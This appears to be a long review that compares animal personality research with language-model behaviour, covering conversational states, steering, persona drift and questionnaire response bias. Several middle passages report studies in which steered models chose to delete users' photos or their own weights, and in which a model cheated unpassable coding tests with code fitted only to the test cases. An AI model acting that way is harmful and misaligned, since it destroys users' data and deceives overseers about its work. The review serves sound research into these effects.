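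Mathot, Dekinga and Piersma (2017), in *An experimental test of state–behaviour feedbacks*, tested whether diet and the size of the gizzard, the muscular part of the stomach, affect each other in red knots. Individuals of this wading bird species differ consistently in both. The researchers gave wild-caught knots food of different quality, which had a large effect on gizzard size. Gizzard size in turn affected how much the birds ate when food was unlimited. Its effect on which food they chose was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant.

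The feedback loop did not maintain the differences in gizzard size that the diets had created. Those differences faded because individual knots had feeding habits that did not depend on their current gizzard size, and because much of their behaviour varied for unknown reasons. Mathot and colleagues conclude that this feedback plays at most a limited role, and suspect that many models overestimate feedback because they leave out everything else that affects behaviour. The experiment was about diet rather than boldness, but the problem is general. In the two equations, the chance terms can easily be larger than the effect of the loop.

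A state can also last without explaining the temperament. *Weak evidence that asset protection underlies temporal or contextual consistency in boldness* (Beveridge, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 100 pillbugs, small crustaceans that roll into a ball when touched. The researchers bumped each one with tweezers and timed how long it took to unroll, up to 24 times over three weeks. This measure of boldness had a repeatability of 0.48. The heaviest pillbug weighed about 18 times as much as the lightest, and the pillbugs' order by weight hardly changed. Yet the correlation between average weight and average time to unroll was only −0.09 (95 per cent interval −0.28 to 0.12). Pillbugs that gained more weight may have been shyer, but the evidence for this was very uncertain.

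For energy reserves, the feeding experiments pooled by Moran and colleagues suggest negative feedback on average. If animals in poor condition get food by taking extra risks, they will catch up with the others and the difference in boldness will fade.

### Responsiveness as a trait

Two mice can score the same when fed but differ in how much hunger changes their scores. If one reacts strongly every time it is hungry, its sensitivity to hunger is a lasting disposition, even though the hunger passes.

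Asher, Friel and colleagues found such a pattern in *Mood and personality interact to determine cognitive biases in pigs* (2016). They kept young pigs in either larger pens with deep straw or smaller pens without straw. They tested how each of 36 pigs responded to isolation and to unfamiliar objects, then placed it on a scale from proactive (more active and less flexible) to reactive (more passive and more flexible).

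The researchers then trained 27 of the pigs to expect sweets from a bowl in one corner of an arena and only coffee beans from a bowl in the opposite corner. When they put the bowl somewhere in between, they interpreted a quick approach as optimism, as if the pig expected sweets. Housing mainly affected the reactive pigs, which were more optimistic in the better pens than in the worse ones. The proactive pigs tended to be optimistic in either. This interaction appeared when the bowl was in the middle (p = 0.025) or nearer the coffee-bean corner (p = 0.028), but not when it was nearer the sweets.

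Asher and colleagues conclude that lasting personality and passing mood together influence how pigs judge uncertain situations, as they do in humans. Their results fit this, but they inferred mood from housing rather than measuring it separately. The pigs had also lived in their pens for at least two weeks before the first personality test, so housing may have affected the personality scores too. Each pig lived in only one kind of pen, so the researchers could not see how much any individual would have changed in the other kind.

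A later experiment found the opposite pattern with a different test. Luo, Reimert and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of early and later life environmental enrichment and personality on attention*, classified piglets at 13 days old by how much they struggled and squealed when held on their backs. At about 11 weeks, 64 pigs went into an arena where a flashing light and a noisily moving door startled them. Proactive pigs from enriched pens were more vigilant during the threat and afterwards looked back towards it more often than some or all of the other groups. The researchers had expected housing to matter more to the reactive pigs.

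Luo and colleagues suggest that the bare arena was a greater shock to pigs used to straw and toys. The two experiments measured different reactions, so they do not directly contradict each other. But they are no reason to call reactive pigs more responsive in general. A pig's housing may affect how it judges a food bowl but not how it reacts to a threat.

Studies of wild great tits also found links between exploration and foraging only under some conditions. Quinn, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *Personality predicts individual responsiveness to the risks of starvation and predation*, offered the birds good and poor food at two feeders, one in a safe place and one in a dangerous place, and then swapped the food. The birds differed in how they adjusted their feeding to the two risks, but these differences were related to how they explored only among birds from dominant social classes. In *Personality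 and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits* (van Overveld and Matthysen, 2013), fast-exploring young birds returned less often to emptied feeders in summer, but exploration was unrelated to these visits in winter.

To show that responsiveness is a trait, researchers need to test each animal several times in each state. Suppose the effect of hunger has a variance of 4 between mice, and the difference between one fed score and one hungry score has an error variance of 6, as in the earlier example. The repeatability of that difference is 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 0.40. With three tests in each state, the error variance falls to 2 and repeatability rises to 0.67.

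### When to remove a state

Whether to remove a state depends on what the score should predict. If the researcher knows an animal's trait value and the effect of its current state, the best prediction is roughly

predicted score = population mean + individual's trait + carry-over × effect of current state

Carry-over is the correlation between the state at the test and the state at the time of interest. Suppose the population mean is 20, and a mouse has a trait value of +4 and a current state effect of +3. If the state is a passing one whose carry-over falls by a fifth each day, the prediction soon approaches the trait alone:

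| Behaviour to predict | Carry-over | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| An hour later | About 1 | 27 |
| A week later | 0.21 | 24.6 |
| A month later | Almost 0 | 24 |
| A month later, if the state lasts | About 1 | 27 |

A researcher who wants to predict an animal's behaviour in the next hour should keep the effect of hunger or a recent fright in the score, because the animal will still be hungry or frightened. To predict behaviour next month, the researcher should remove the effects of states that will have passed and keep the effects of those that will remain. Whether a state lasts because it changes slowly or because feedback maintains it does not affect this prediction. But the researcher has to measure the state again to check that it lasts, and cannot assume that it does just because a feedback loop is possible.

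The repeatability of the behaviour itself also needs checking over the period the score is meant to cover. *Metabolic rate does not explain performance on a short-term memory task* reports that boldness in young chickens had a repeatability of 0.45 across trials. However, the time they took to leave a shelter had a repeatability of only 0.01 between the trials before and after a series of memory tests, so a chick's score before the tests would have barely predicted its behaviour after them.

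Predicting behaviour in another environment is harder, because a state can last for months in one place and end as soon as the animal moves. Moving an animal away from dominant cage-mates can end the hunger they caused, for example, but it doesn't change the animal's body size. The effect of a state can also depend on the environment. In *Environment-dependence of behavioural consistency in adult male European green lizards (Lacerta viridis)*, among lizards given plenty of food, risk-taking had a repeatability of 0.59 in those with little time to bask but almost zero in those with more. Each group had only nine or ten lizards, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a score is equally dependable in every environment.

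To predict an animal's behaviour in a new environment, a researcher should remove the effects of states that the animal will leave behind and estimate how it responds to the conditions it will meet. For example, a shelter predicting how a dog will behave after months in a home should discount the dog's fear of the kennel. The shelter should still consider whether the dog tends to become frightened in unfamiliar places, at least when predicting its first few days in the home. Testing the dog again in a foster home would help to separate this tendency from its fear of the kennel.

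## What acts as a passing state in a language model conversation

The text that comes before a test can change a language model's behaviour from one test to the next. Hunger and time of day have no direct equivalent in a model, because it has no metabolism, hormones or body clock. But a model's score, like an animal's, can mix a lasting property with a temporary effect, which for the model comes from the conversation. This is true whether or not the model feels anything. The effect can disappear as soon as someone opens a new conversation, whereas a dog can stay frightened for some time after it leaves a kennel.

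### What carries over from one turn to the next

A language model contains billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training and which stay fixed during an ordinary conversation. To reply, the model takes in its context, which is all the text so far, including any instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies. It uses the weights and the context to compute many internal values, called its activity, and from these a probability for each possible next word. The software usually picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

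Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a reply depends only on the weights, the context and chance, unless an experimenter interferes with the model's internal activity. In the equation for animal scores, the weights would roughly correspond to the trait, the context to the state, and the random choice of words to the error. The match is loose because the weights also determine how strongly a given context affects a model's replies, much as a mouse's sensitivity to hunger may be part of its disposition.

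Earlier turns in a conversation can change a test's result, much as handling an animal before a test can. But a frightened mouse calms down with time, whereas nothing happens inside a model between messages. A user who replies after a day will get the same range of responses as one who replies at once, unless something in the text shows how much time has passed. An upsetting message also stays in the context, although later messages may outweigh it.

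A new conversation completely removes the influence of the old one if no text carries over. Some systems, however, save notes from earlier conversations in a memory file and add them to each new conversation. If the same notes or instructions open every test, their effect will repeat and look like a lasting property of the model. A fixed feeding order can cause the same pseudo-repeatability in mice.

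With a language model, unlike an animal, researchers can run identical copies from the same starting point, some with a particular text in the context and some without. No copy has taken the test before, so there is no one-trial tolerance to correct for. Researchers still need many runs with and without the text, because copies with the same context can reply differently by chance.

### Description, consequences and direct intervention

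Schulz and Scheuber distinguish three ways of inducing a state. The first is to describe it, so that the input names or portrays the state, as in a trauma story or an instruction to act anxious. The second is to let the state follow from the results of the model's own actions, such as using tools that keep failing, without naming it anywhere in the input. The third, which they call perturbation, is to edit the model's weights or change its activity directly.

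To show why the method matters, they cite an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. Some people received a shock after seeing the face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted. The same visible response can therefore come from different processes.

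### Trauma stories and an anxiety questionnaire

In the best-known example of description, a 2025 experiment that Schulz and Scheuber examine in detail, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 20 items of a clinical questionnaire that measures people's anxiety at the moment of answering. With the questions alone, GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in a person. When the questions followed a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it scored in the high-anxiety range. Adding a relaxation text after the story brought the score partway back down.

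This is a confound for anyone using such a questionnaire to measure a model's character, whatever the explanation. But the scores do not show that GPT-4 was in anything like an anxious state. Its training text included clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts, so it could have produced the answers that usually follow a story about an ambush by continuing the text in the same tone. This explanation does not apply to a rat that freezes after a shock, because the rat has not learned from written descriptions of fear.

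Schulz and Scheuber tested the explanation by showing the texts to three models from companies other than GPT-4's developer, telling them what the experiment would measure, and asking what a person who had read the texts would score. All three predicted the direction and approximate size of both the rise and the fall, though not the score for each text. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text, since a model that had such a state would give the same answers.

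Two results did not fit the predictions. In the original experiment, the score also fell after a vacuum-cleaner manual, which Ben-Zion and colleagues had used as a neutral comparison, but this did not happen when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four newer models. The relaxation texts also lowered the score of one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by more than any model had predicted, and did so again in repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber do not count either result as evidence of a state, but they think the larger fall is a reason to study what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

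In a similar study, Wekenborg and colleagues used written scenarios to induce sadness, anxiety and other states in several models, and found that a mindfulness exercise lowered the models' ratings of these states. But the exercise also lowered the ratings by more than half in models where they had induced nothing. Much of the apparent relief could therefore be a direct effect of calming text on the answers.

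Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies that used a machine trained on text tested whether that text could explain the result.

A model that only continues an anxious tone can still be in a passing state in the sense used for animals, because its condition has temporarily changed and altered its behaviour. A higher anxiety score on the questionnaire does not show how far this change extends, such as whether the model would also make more cautious choices or more mistakes in its next task.

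### Telling a model again and again that it is wrong

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) recorded what nine models wrote when a user kept rejecting their answers. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. In the longest version, the user replied seven times that the answer was wrong and asked the model to try again. Other versions used two or four rejections, ordinary questions such as what the capital of France is, or insults and sarcasm.

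Another model scored each reply for expressed frustration, from 0 to 10. A score of 5 or more meant strong negative emotion, as in a reply describing the model's own struggling brain as "horrible and terrible". To check the scoring, a second model rescored 260 replies, and 78 per cent of its scores were within one point of the first model's.

In the seven-rejection version, more than 70 per cent of conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reached a distress score of at least 5, compared with below 1 per cent for every model from another developer. Google's Gemini models also showed raised distress. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in its first reply to 5.5 in its eighth, so a researcher who tested only the first reply would have missed most of the difference between models.

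The neutral rejections fit the idea of consequences inducing a state, because they respond to the model's answers and mention no feeling. The insults fit less well because they describe an emotional scene. The rejections came regardless of what the model answered, so they resemble an inescapable shock to a rat more than ordinary feedback. All the versions included rejections, so comparing them does not show how much of the rise came from the rejections and how much from the length of the conversation. A model could still have learned from human text that people who fail repeatedly become upset.

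However, training text alone does not explain why the models differed so much. Soligo and colleagues compared three models with their base versions, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each one the start of a reply and let it continue. When that start was a neutral opening to a puzzle answer, the base version of Gemma became highly frustrated in 2 per cent of continuations and the finished version in 6 per cent. The finished versions of Qwen and OLMo, two other open models, never did. Later training seems to have made Gemma more reactive and the other two less reactive.

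The researchers tried to calm Gemma in two ways. Adding reassuring sentences to the conversation lowered its average frustration from 4.3 to 2 in the shorter tests, but 10.5 per cent of replies still scored 5 or more. Changing the weights worked much better. The researchers trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, to make calm replies more likely. Across all the tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. This training affects every new conversation, while reassurance affects only the conversation that contains it.

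The retrained model still recovered poorly. When Soligo and colleagues gave it the beginning of an extremely distressed reply, 38 per cent of its continuations scored 5 or more. No other model recovered consistently either. A model's own words become part of its context, so a despairing reply makes another one more likely. A similar feedback loop may keep a thin fish hungry and cautious, but the model's loop ends as soon as a new conversation starts.

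### Injecting a state that the model does not report

Researchers can alter a model's activity directly and leave the text unchanged, which avoids one problem with stories and rejections. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) did this with pain in *The Pain Axis*. They recorded the activity of 25 open models processing sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain, and sentences about fear, disgust, harmless sensations and neutral events. They then subtracted the average activity for the second group from the average for the first to get a "pain direction", a pattern that is stronger when the text is about pain. Adding such a pattern to a model's activity while it is working is known as steering.

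Tagliabue and colleagues then offered models a choice of buttons. After some extra training, steered Qwen 2.5 models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials. Without steering, the figure was 0 to 5 per cent.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models can report this state. Ferrara steered three models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked each whether anything had changed. The answer options were pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing. Because steering also changes what a model writes, a model could infer the state from its own text. To control for this, Ferrara showed the same text to an unsteered copy and asked it the same question.

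Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the three models, never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. The two smaller models hardly ever named the injected emotion unless the unsteered copy did too. Keeping the steering on during the question made little difference at roughly the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, and at most 1.9 per cent of reports named pain. At a higher strength, one model named pain in 38 per cent of reports, but it also named pain in 38 per cent of cases when judging the tone of someone else's neutral passage.

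The steering did change the models' choices. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B pressed the harmful button in Ferrara's version of the task.

| Choice | No steering | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0.0% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 3.2% | 22.5% |
| Delete the user's photos or press a switch that does nothing | 0.0% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 2.0% | 18.8% |
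| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 5.9% | 89.4% | 51.2% | 8.2% | 35.9% |

Pain had a much larger effect than sadness when the alternative was a lamp, but their effects were equal when the alternative did nothing. Even a random direction led to some harmful choices, so part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model in general. The order of the buttons also mattered. In a related task, the pain direction led the same model to delete the user's files in 67 per cent of trials when the harmful button came first in the description, and in 9 per cent when it came second.

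Although the models did not name the injected state in their reports, a simple classifier could still distinguish pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy from their activity just before the report. After a little extra training, the models could name the injected state correctly on new tasks, but this ability barely extended to states outside the training. Without such training, a questionnaire would have missed a state that strongly affected what the models did.

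It is less clear that the injected state should be called "pain". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how much of the original result could be reproduced from simple word statistics, using fixed lists of numbers that represent how words occur together in text. These separated pain sentences from everyday statements fairly well, but only weakly from descriptions of intense pleasure, whereas the language models separated pain from both. So the models' pain direction captures more than word associations. Even so, *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that steering can work simply because a model uses emotion concepts to predict text. On this view, better evidence that a model has an emotion of its own would be activity that tracks what has happened to the model and that human emotion concepts cannot fully explain.

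### Is there a mood between the words?

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then used its activity while processing the stories to find a direction for each emotion.

These directions also affected behaviour outside storytelling. On seven programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model sometimes cheated, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Cheating rose from about 5 to 70 per cent as the researchers went from steering against the "desperate" direction to steering towards it. In one example, a steered model cheated even though its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

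However, the researchers did not find a steady signal for the assistant's mood. The activity mostly followed the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. They also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was talking about something else. It did well on the invented dialogues used to develop it, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content.

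Earlier text can still affect later activity. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described the same anniversary party in the same words. The "happy" activity differed between the two versions as the description of the party began, and was again clearly higher in the "really good" version just before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if the model has a longer-lasting emotional state, it may be implicit in the values computed from earlier text, which the model can draw on when they become relevant. Such a state would have an effect only when drawn on, whereas a raised hormone level affects an animal all the time.

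### Drift in longer conversations

Changes can build up without a trauma story or an injection. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that LLaMA-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models drift from their usual helpful character. They compared three models' activity when answering normally with their activity when playing up to 275 other roles, from consultant to ghost. The difference gave a scale with the usual assistant at one end. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user.

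In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. They drifted much further from it when the user described emotional problems or discussed the nature and self-awareness of AI. A score taken at the end of a long conversation may therefore differ from one taken at the start, by an amount that depends on the topic.

The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the scale, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. These figures do not establish that, because messages in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so a lasting effect of the first few turns could produce a similar pattern. A clearer test would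 be to give copies of a model the same message after different conversations.

Another of their experiments comes close to this. They first told a model to play one of the 275 roles and answer a harmless question, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further its first answer was from the assistant end of the scale, the more likely it was to give a harmful reply to the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role instruction was still in the context, so the result shows that earlier text can affect a later test, but not that the effect would persist after the subject changes.

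Measuring the drift can also change it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, followed eight models through 100 ten-turn conversations and used the models' activity to estimate wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each reply, they also asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9. They left these questions and ratings out of the conversation so that one measurement could not affect the next.

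On average, the activity measures of wellbeing, interest and focus fell over the ten turns, while the models' own ratings of them rose. This may be partly because asking for a rating changed the state being measured. Compared with the user's real next message, a rating question shifted the activity measures by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much, so mentioning feelings did not cause the shift. All the questions asked for a single number, and this abrupt change of task may explain some of the shift.

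The ratings matched the activity after the question much better than the activity before it. In the cases with a reliable positive link, the activity before the question explained on average 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the activity after it explained 13.6 per cent. Putting the question to a separate copy keeps it from affecting the rest of the conversation, but the copy's answer still mostly reflects its activity after the question.

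## Measuring which part of a model's score is stable

Researchers can separate the stable and changing parts of a model's score with much the same statistics they use for animals, but they first have to decide what counts as one individual. That is harder for a model than for a mouse, because the same weights can produce a careful tax adviser's replies in one conversation and a reckless gambler's in the next.

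### What counts as the individual

A researcher comparing how cautious two developers' models are can treat each set of weights as an individual. A company that runs a customer-service assistant is more interested in the weights together with its own instructions, because customers always encounter the two together. Social scientists who use models to imitate survey respondents want an assigned character to stay the same whichever model plays it, so for them the character is the individual. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treat each model in its default state as one individual but call the choice of what counts as an individual an open question.

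The choice decides which variance counts as trait. Suppose two models each play a shy character and a bold one, and the scores contain no other variation:

| | Shy character | Bold character | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Model B | 14 | 34 | 24 |
| Character's average | 12 | 32 | 22 |

The models' averages lie 2 points either side of the overall mean, giving a variance of 4. The characters' averages lie 10 points either side, giving a variance of 100. If we treat the weights as the individual, the trait share is 4 of the total 104, or 4 per cent, and the rest is an effect of the instructions. If we treat the character as the individual, the trait share is 96 per cent and the difference between models is a nuisance. If we treat each pairing of model and character as an individual, all the variance is trait.

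Real data can be just as lopsided. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models instructions, in three wordings, to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD characteristics. In another condition, the models had no character to play. Each model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Three models without access to the instructions then rated the descriptions on the observer's version of the same questionnaire. The researchers ran each combination about 50 times, for a total of 3,473 conversations.

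| Source of variance | Self-report | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned character | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The trait share for self-reports is above 90 per cent if we treat each character as an individual, but only 0.3 per cent if we compare the models themselves. The high figure also depends on the researchers' choice of characters, whose average self-reports were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. Three characters of similar severity would have produced a much smaller share.

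### Identical runs and altered questions

The small residual, which Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues take as evidence of strong stability across independent conversations, shows this only for conversations that begin with the same text. Within each combination, every copy of a model received the same instructions and the same task, so only the random choice of words differed. The nearest animal equivalent would be to test 50 identical, equally hungry copies of one mouse, whose close agreement would not show how the mouse behaves after a meal.

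The percentages also understate some effects of wording. For the moderate character, the average self-report was 21.1 when the instructions described the symptoms in sentences and 15.1 when they gave the symptoms as ratings on a scale. For the high character, the ratings produced a slightly higher score, 30.1 compared with 28.2. These opposite effects partly cancel in the average effect of wording. The statistical model had no term for wording that affects characters differently, so the residual included that difference. Because the characters' scores were so far apart, even a six-point shift looks small as a share of the total.

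*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) compares questionnaire scores from identical runs with scores taken over a continuing conversation. In five of six models, scores typically varied by only 2 to 4 per cent of their average across 50 identical runs, and in 30 per cent of cases an item received the same score every time. But scores rose in four of five models over nine neutral exchanges, so agreement between separate runs did not predict stability as a conversation continued.

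In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) varied the questions instead. They gave 25 open models two personality questionnaires with five-point answer scales, using 250 random item orders and 100 paraphrases of each item. In most of the experiments, they switched off random word choice, so nearly all the variation came from changes in the text. Larger models were more consistent, but even for models with more than 400 billion weights, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points.

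Item order affects a model's answers by changing the context. The models answered all the questions in a single conversation, so reordering the questions changed what came before each one, much as a swim before the plus-maze changes what a mouse has just experienced. To measure this effect, Tosato and colleagues compared continuous conversations with ones that restarted for every question. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in context made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights, but less variable in the four larger ones. In those four, paraphrasing the questions also caused more variation than reordering them did.

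Asking models to reason in writing before answering generally made their answers more variable too, because they wrote different justifications in different runs, which led to different answers.

Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for genuinely consistent behaviour. Their results do not establish this, because whether a standard deviation of 0.3 across orders is large depends on how much the models differ from one another. If the models' average answers to an item had a standard deviation of 0.6, repeatability would be 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.09), or 0.80. If that standard deviation were only 0.15, repeatability would be 0.20. The experiment does show that one questionnaire given in one order is poor evidence of a small difference between two models.

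### The same character in different conversations

In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues followed 1,370 conversations for 18 turns. The other speaker was a model that listened without judgement and asked simple questions. The researchers collected questionnaires and observer ratings after turns 6, 12 and 18.

| Assigned character | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
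|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

Self-reports hardly changed, but observers' ratings of the moderate and high characters fell. For the high character, the drop ranged from 1.6 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 in GPT 5.1. The self-reports likely stayed steady because the character description remains in the context, so a model can use it to fill in the questionnaire regardless of what it has written since.

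The fading is less certain. The conversation may have moved to subjects that brought out less of the character, and the observers may judge long texts differently from short ones. Agreement between observers also fell, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Five psychologists agreed closely with the observers' ratings, but they checked only 20 workday descriptions from the first experiment.

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, varied the whole setting. They told a model to be high or low on one of the Big Five traits and had it talk to a second model with no assigned personality. The two got acquainted, argued over a refund, agreed on which artworks to save from a fire, or discussed a personal disappointment. A third model then rated the personality the first one showed. The high and low versions differed most clearly when the models were getting acquainted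 or choosing artworks, and less when they were arguing over the refund or discussing the disappointment.

The effect on decisions changed as well. The table shows how often the two models reached agreement.

| Assigned trait | Refund dispute, high | Refund dispute, low | Artwork task, high | Artwork task, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
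| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Extraverted models agreed twice as often as introverted ones in the artwork task, but half as often in the refund dispute. All the figures are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten conversations per condition, so a single conversation could account for the refund reversal. The difference in the artwork task is harder to attribute to chance. Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the overall pattern as adaptation to the situation, as in people, rather than inconsistency. Under either interpretation, a score from one setting would be a poor guide to the size of the difference in another.

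*Stick to your Role!* (2024), an early study of now-outdated models, tested whether simulated characters kept the same rank order on personal values after conversations on different topics. Every model preserved the order less well than people do, even though the comparison gave the models an advantage.

Characters used to simulate a population can also be too stable, so a very high trait share may be a fault. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) compared simulated people with Reddit users, based on the users' posts, and found that those with fixed written profiles behaved almost the same in every situation, far more so than real people. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, had estimated that 72 to 74 per cent of the variance in the personality Reddit users express is between the same person's posts in different communities, although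 this includes measurement error. These results are compatible with those of Han, Kwon and Gratch, because a character can change with the situation and still change less than a person would.

### What a model reports and what it does

Self-reports can be stable without predicting behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over when some carried a penalty. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the question again with a user's contrary opinion, to test whether it would change its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The researchers collected 27 outputs per condition, using three system prompts, three levels of randomness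 and three runs.

About 24 per cent of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent went in the direction expected from research on people, where chance would give 50 per cent. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly increased its self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave way to the user.

The largest models did somewhat better. For Qwen3 235B, the only model clearly above chance, 82 per cent of the links went in the expected direction. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may match their self-reports more closely. A reliable link could also help predict what a model does, even if it differs from the human one. But the study gives no reason to treat a repeatable questionnaire score as a measure of caution or honesty in use.

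After six models were trained to follow instructions, their self-reports varied 40 per cent less on the Big Five and 45 per cent less on self-control than those of their base versions. The trained models may only be filling in questionnaires more consistently, but a developer could mistake this for a more consistent temperament.

### Errors that repeat

Part of a stable questionnaire score may reflect response bias, such as a tendency to choose high numbers, rather than the trait being measured. Both people and models can have this bias. Good questionnaires include reversed items to detect it. In a test of neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to choose high numbers agrees with both.

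On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff separate the two like this:

trait = 3 + (average on ordinary items − average on reversed items) ÷ 2

bias = (average on ordinary items + average on reversed items) ÷ 2 − 3

Suppose a person averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. Their trait estimate is 4 and their bias is 0. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of +1. On a questionnaire without reversed items, the person and the model would both score 4 and look equally neurotic.

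Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Respondents who score high on ordinary items should score low on reversed ones if traits cause most of the differences between respondents, and high on both if bias does. For neuroticism, the correlation between average scores on the two kinds of item was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. The share of variance due to bias is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2, which gives 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across all five traits, this share ranged from 9 to 16 per cent in people and from 81 to 90 per cent in models.

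The bias was steady within each model, especially across questionnaires of the same type, so repeating the test does not remove it and only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. The bias also makes a test look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and decision tasks, answers to different items agreed strongly when few or no items were reversed, and hardly at all when about half were. The correlation between the share of reversed items and this agreement was −0.95.

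The figure of 81 to 90 per cent is probably too high for the strongest models. Of the 56 models, 46 were open and had at most 70 billion weights. Five of the 56 gave the same answer to every item in the Big Five questionnaire, and without them the correlations were weaker but still positive. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones, but still more than twice that of the average human profile.

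Other shared tendencies can affect many tests at once. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in their scores. It partly reflected how readily a model agreed with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable the statements were. Two models could therefore differ on tests of empathy, mindfulness and emotional control because of this one component. Models from the same company could score far apart on it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, on a range of about −10 to 8.

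Stable differences remain once researchers allow for bias. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open models to rate words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral they were. The vocabulary came to 107,083 words, and each model repeated each rating five times. The researchers split the ratings into parts:

rating = overall mean + word + model's bias + model's own view of that word + residual

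The fourth part accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word was to 34.0 per cent for its association with gender. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from those of other models. So the models differ in lasting ways that a general habit of answering high or low cannot explain. But the ratings came from prompts that asked only for a number, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in richer contexts or predict other behaviour.

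### Crossing models with contexts

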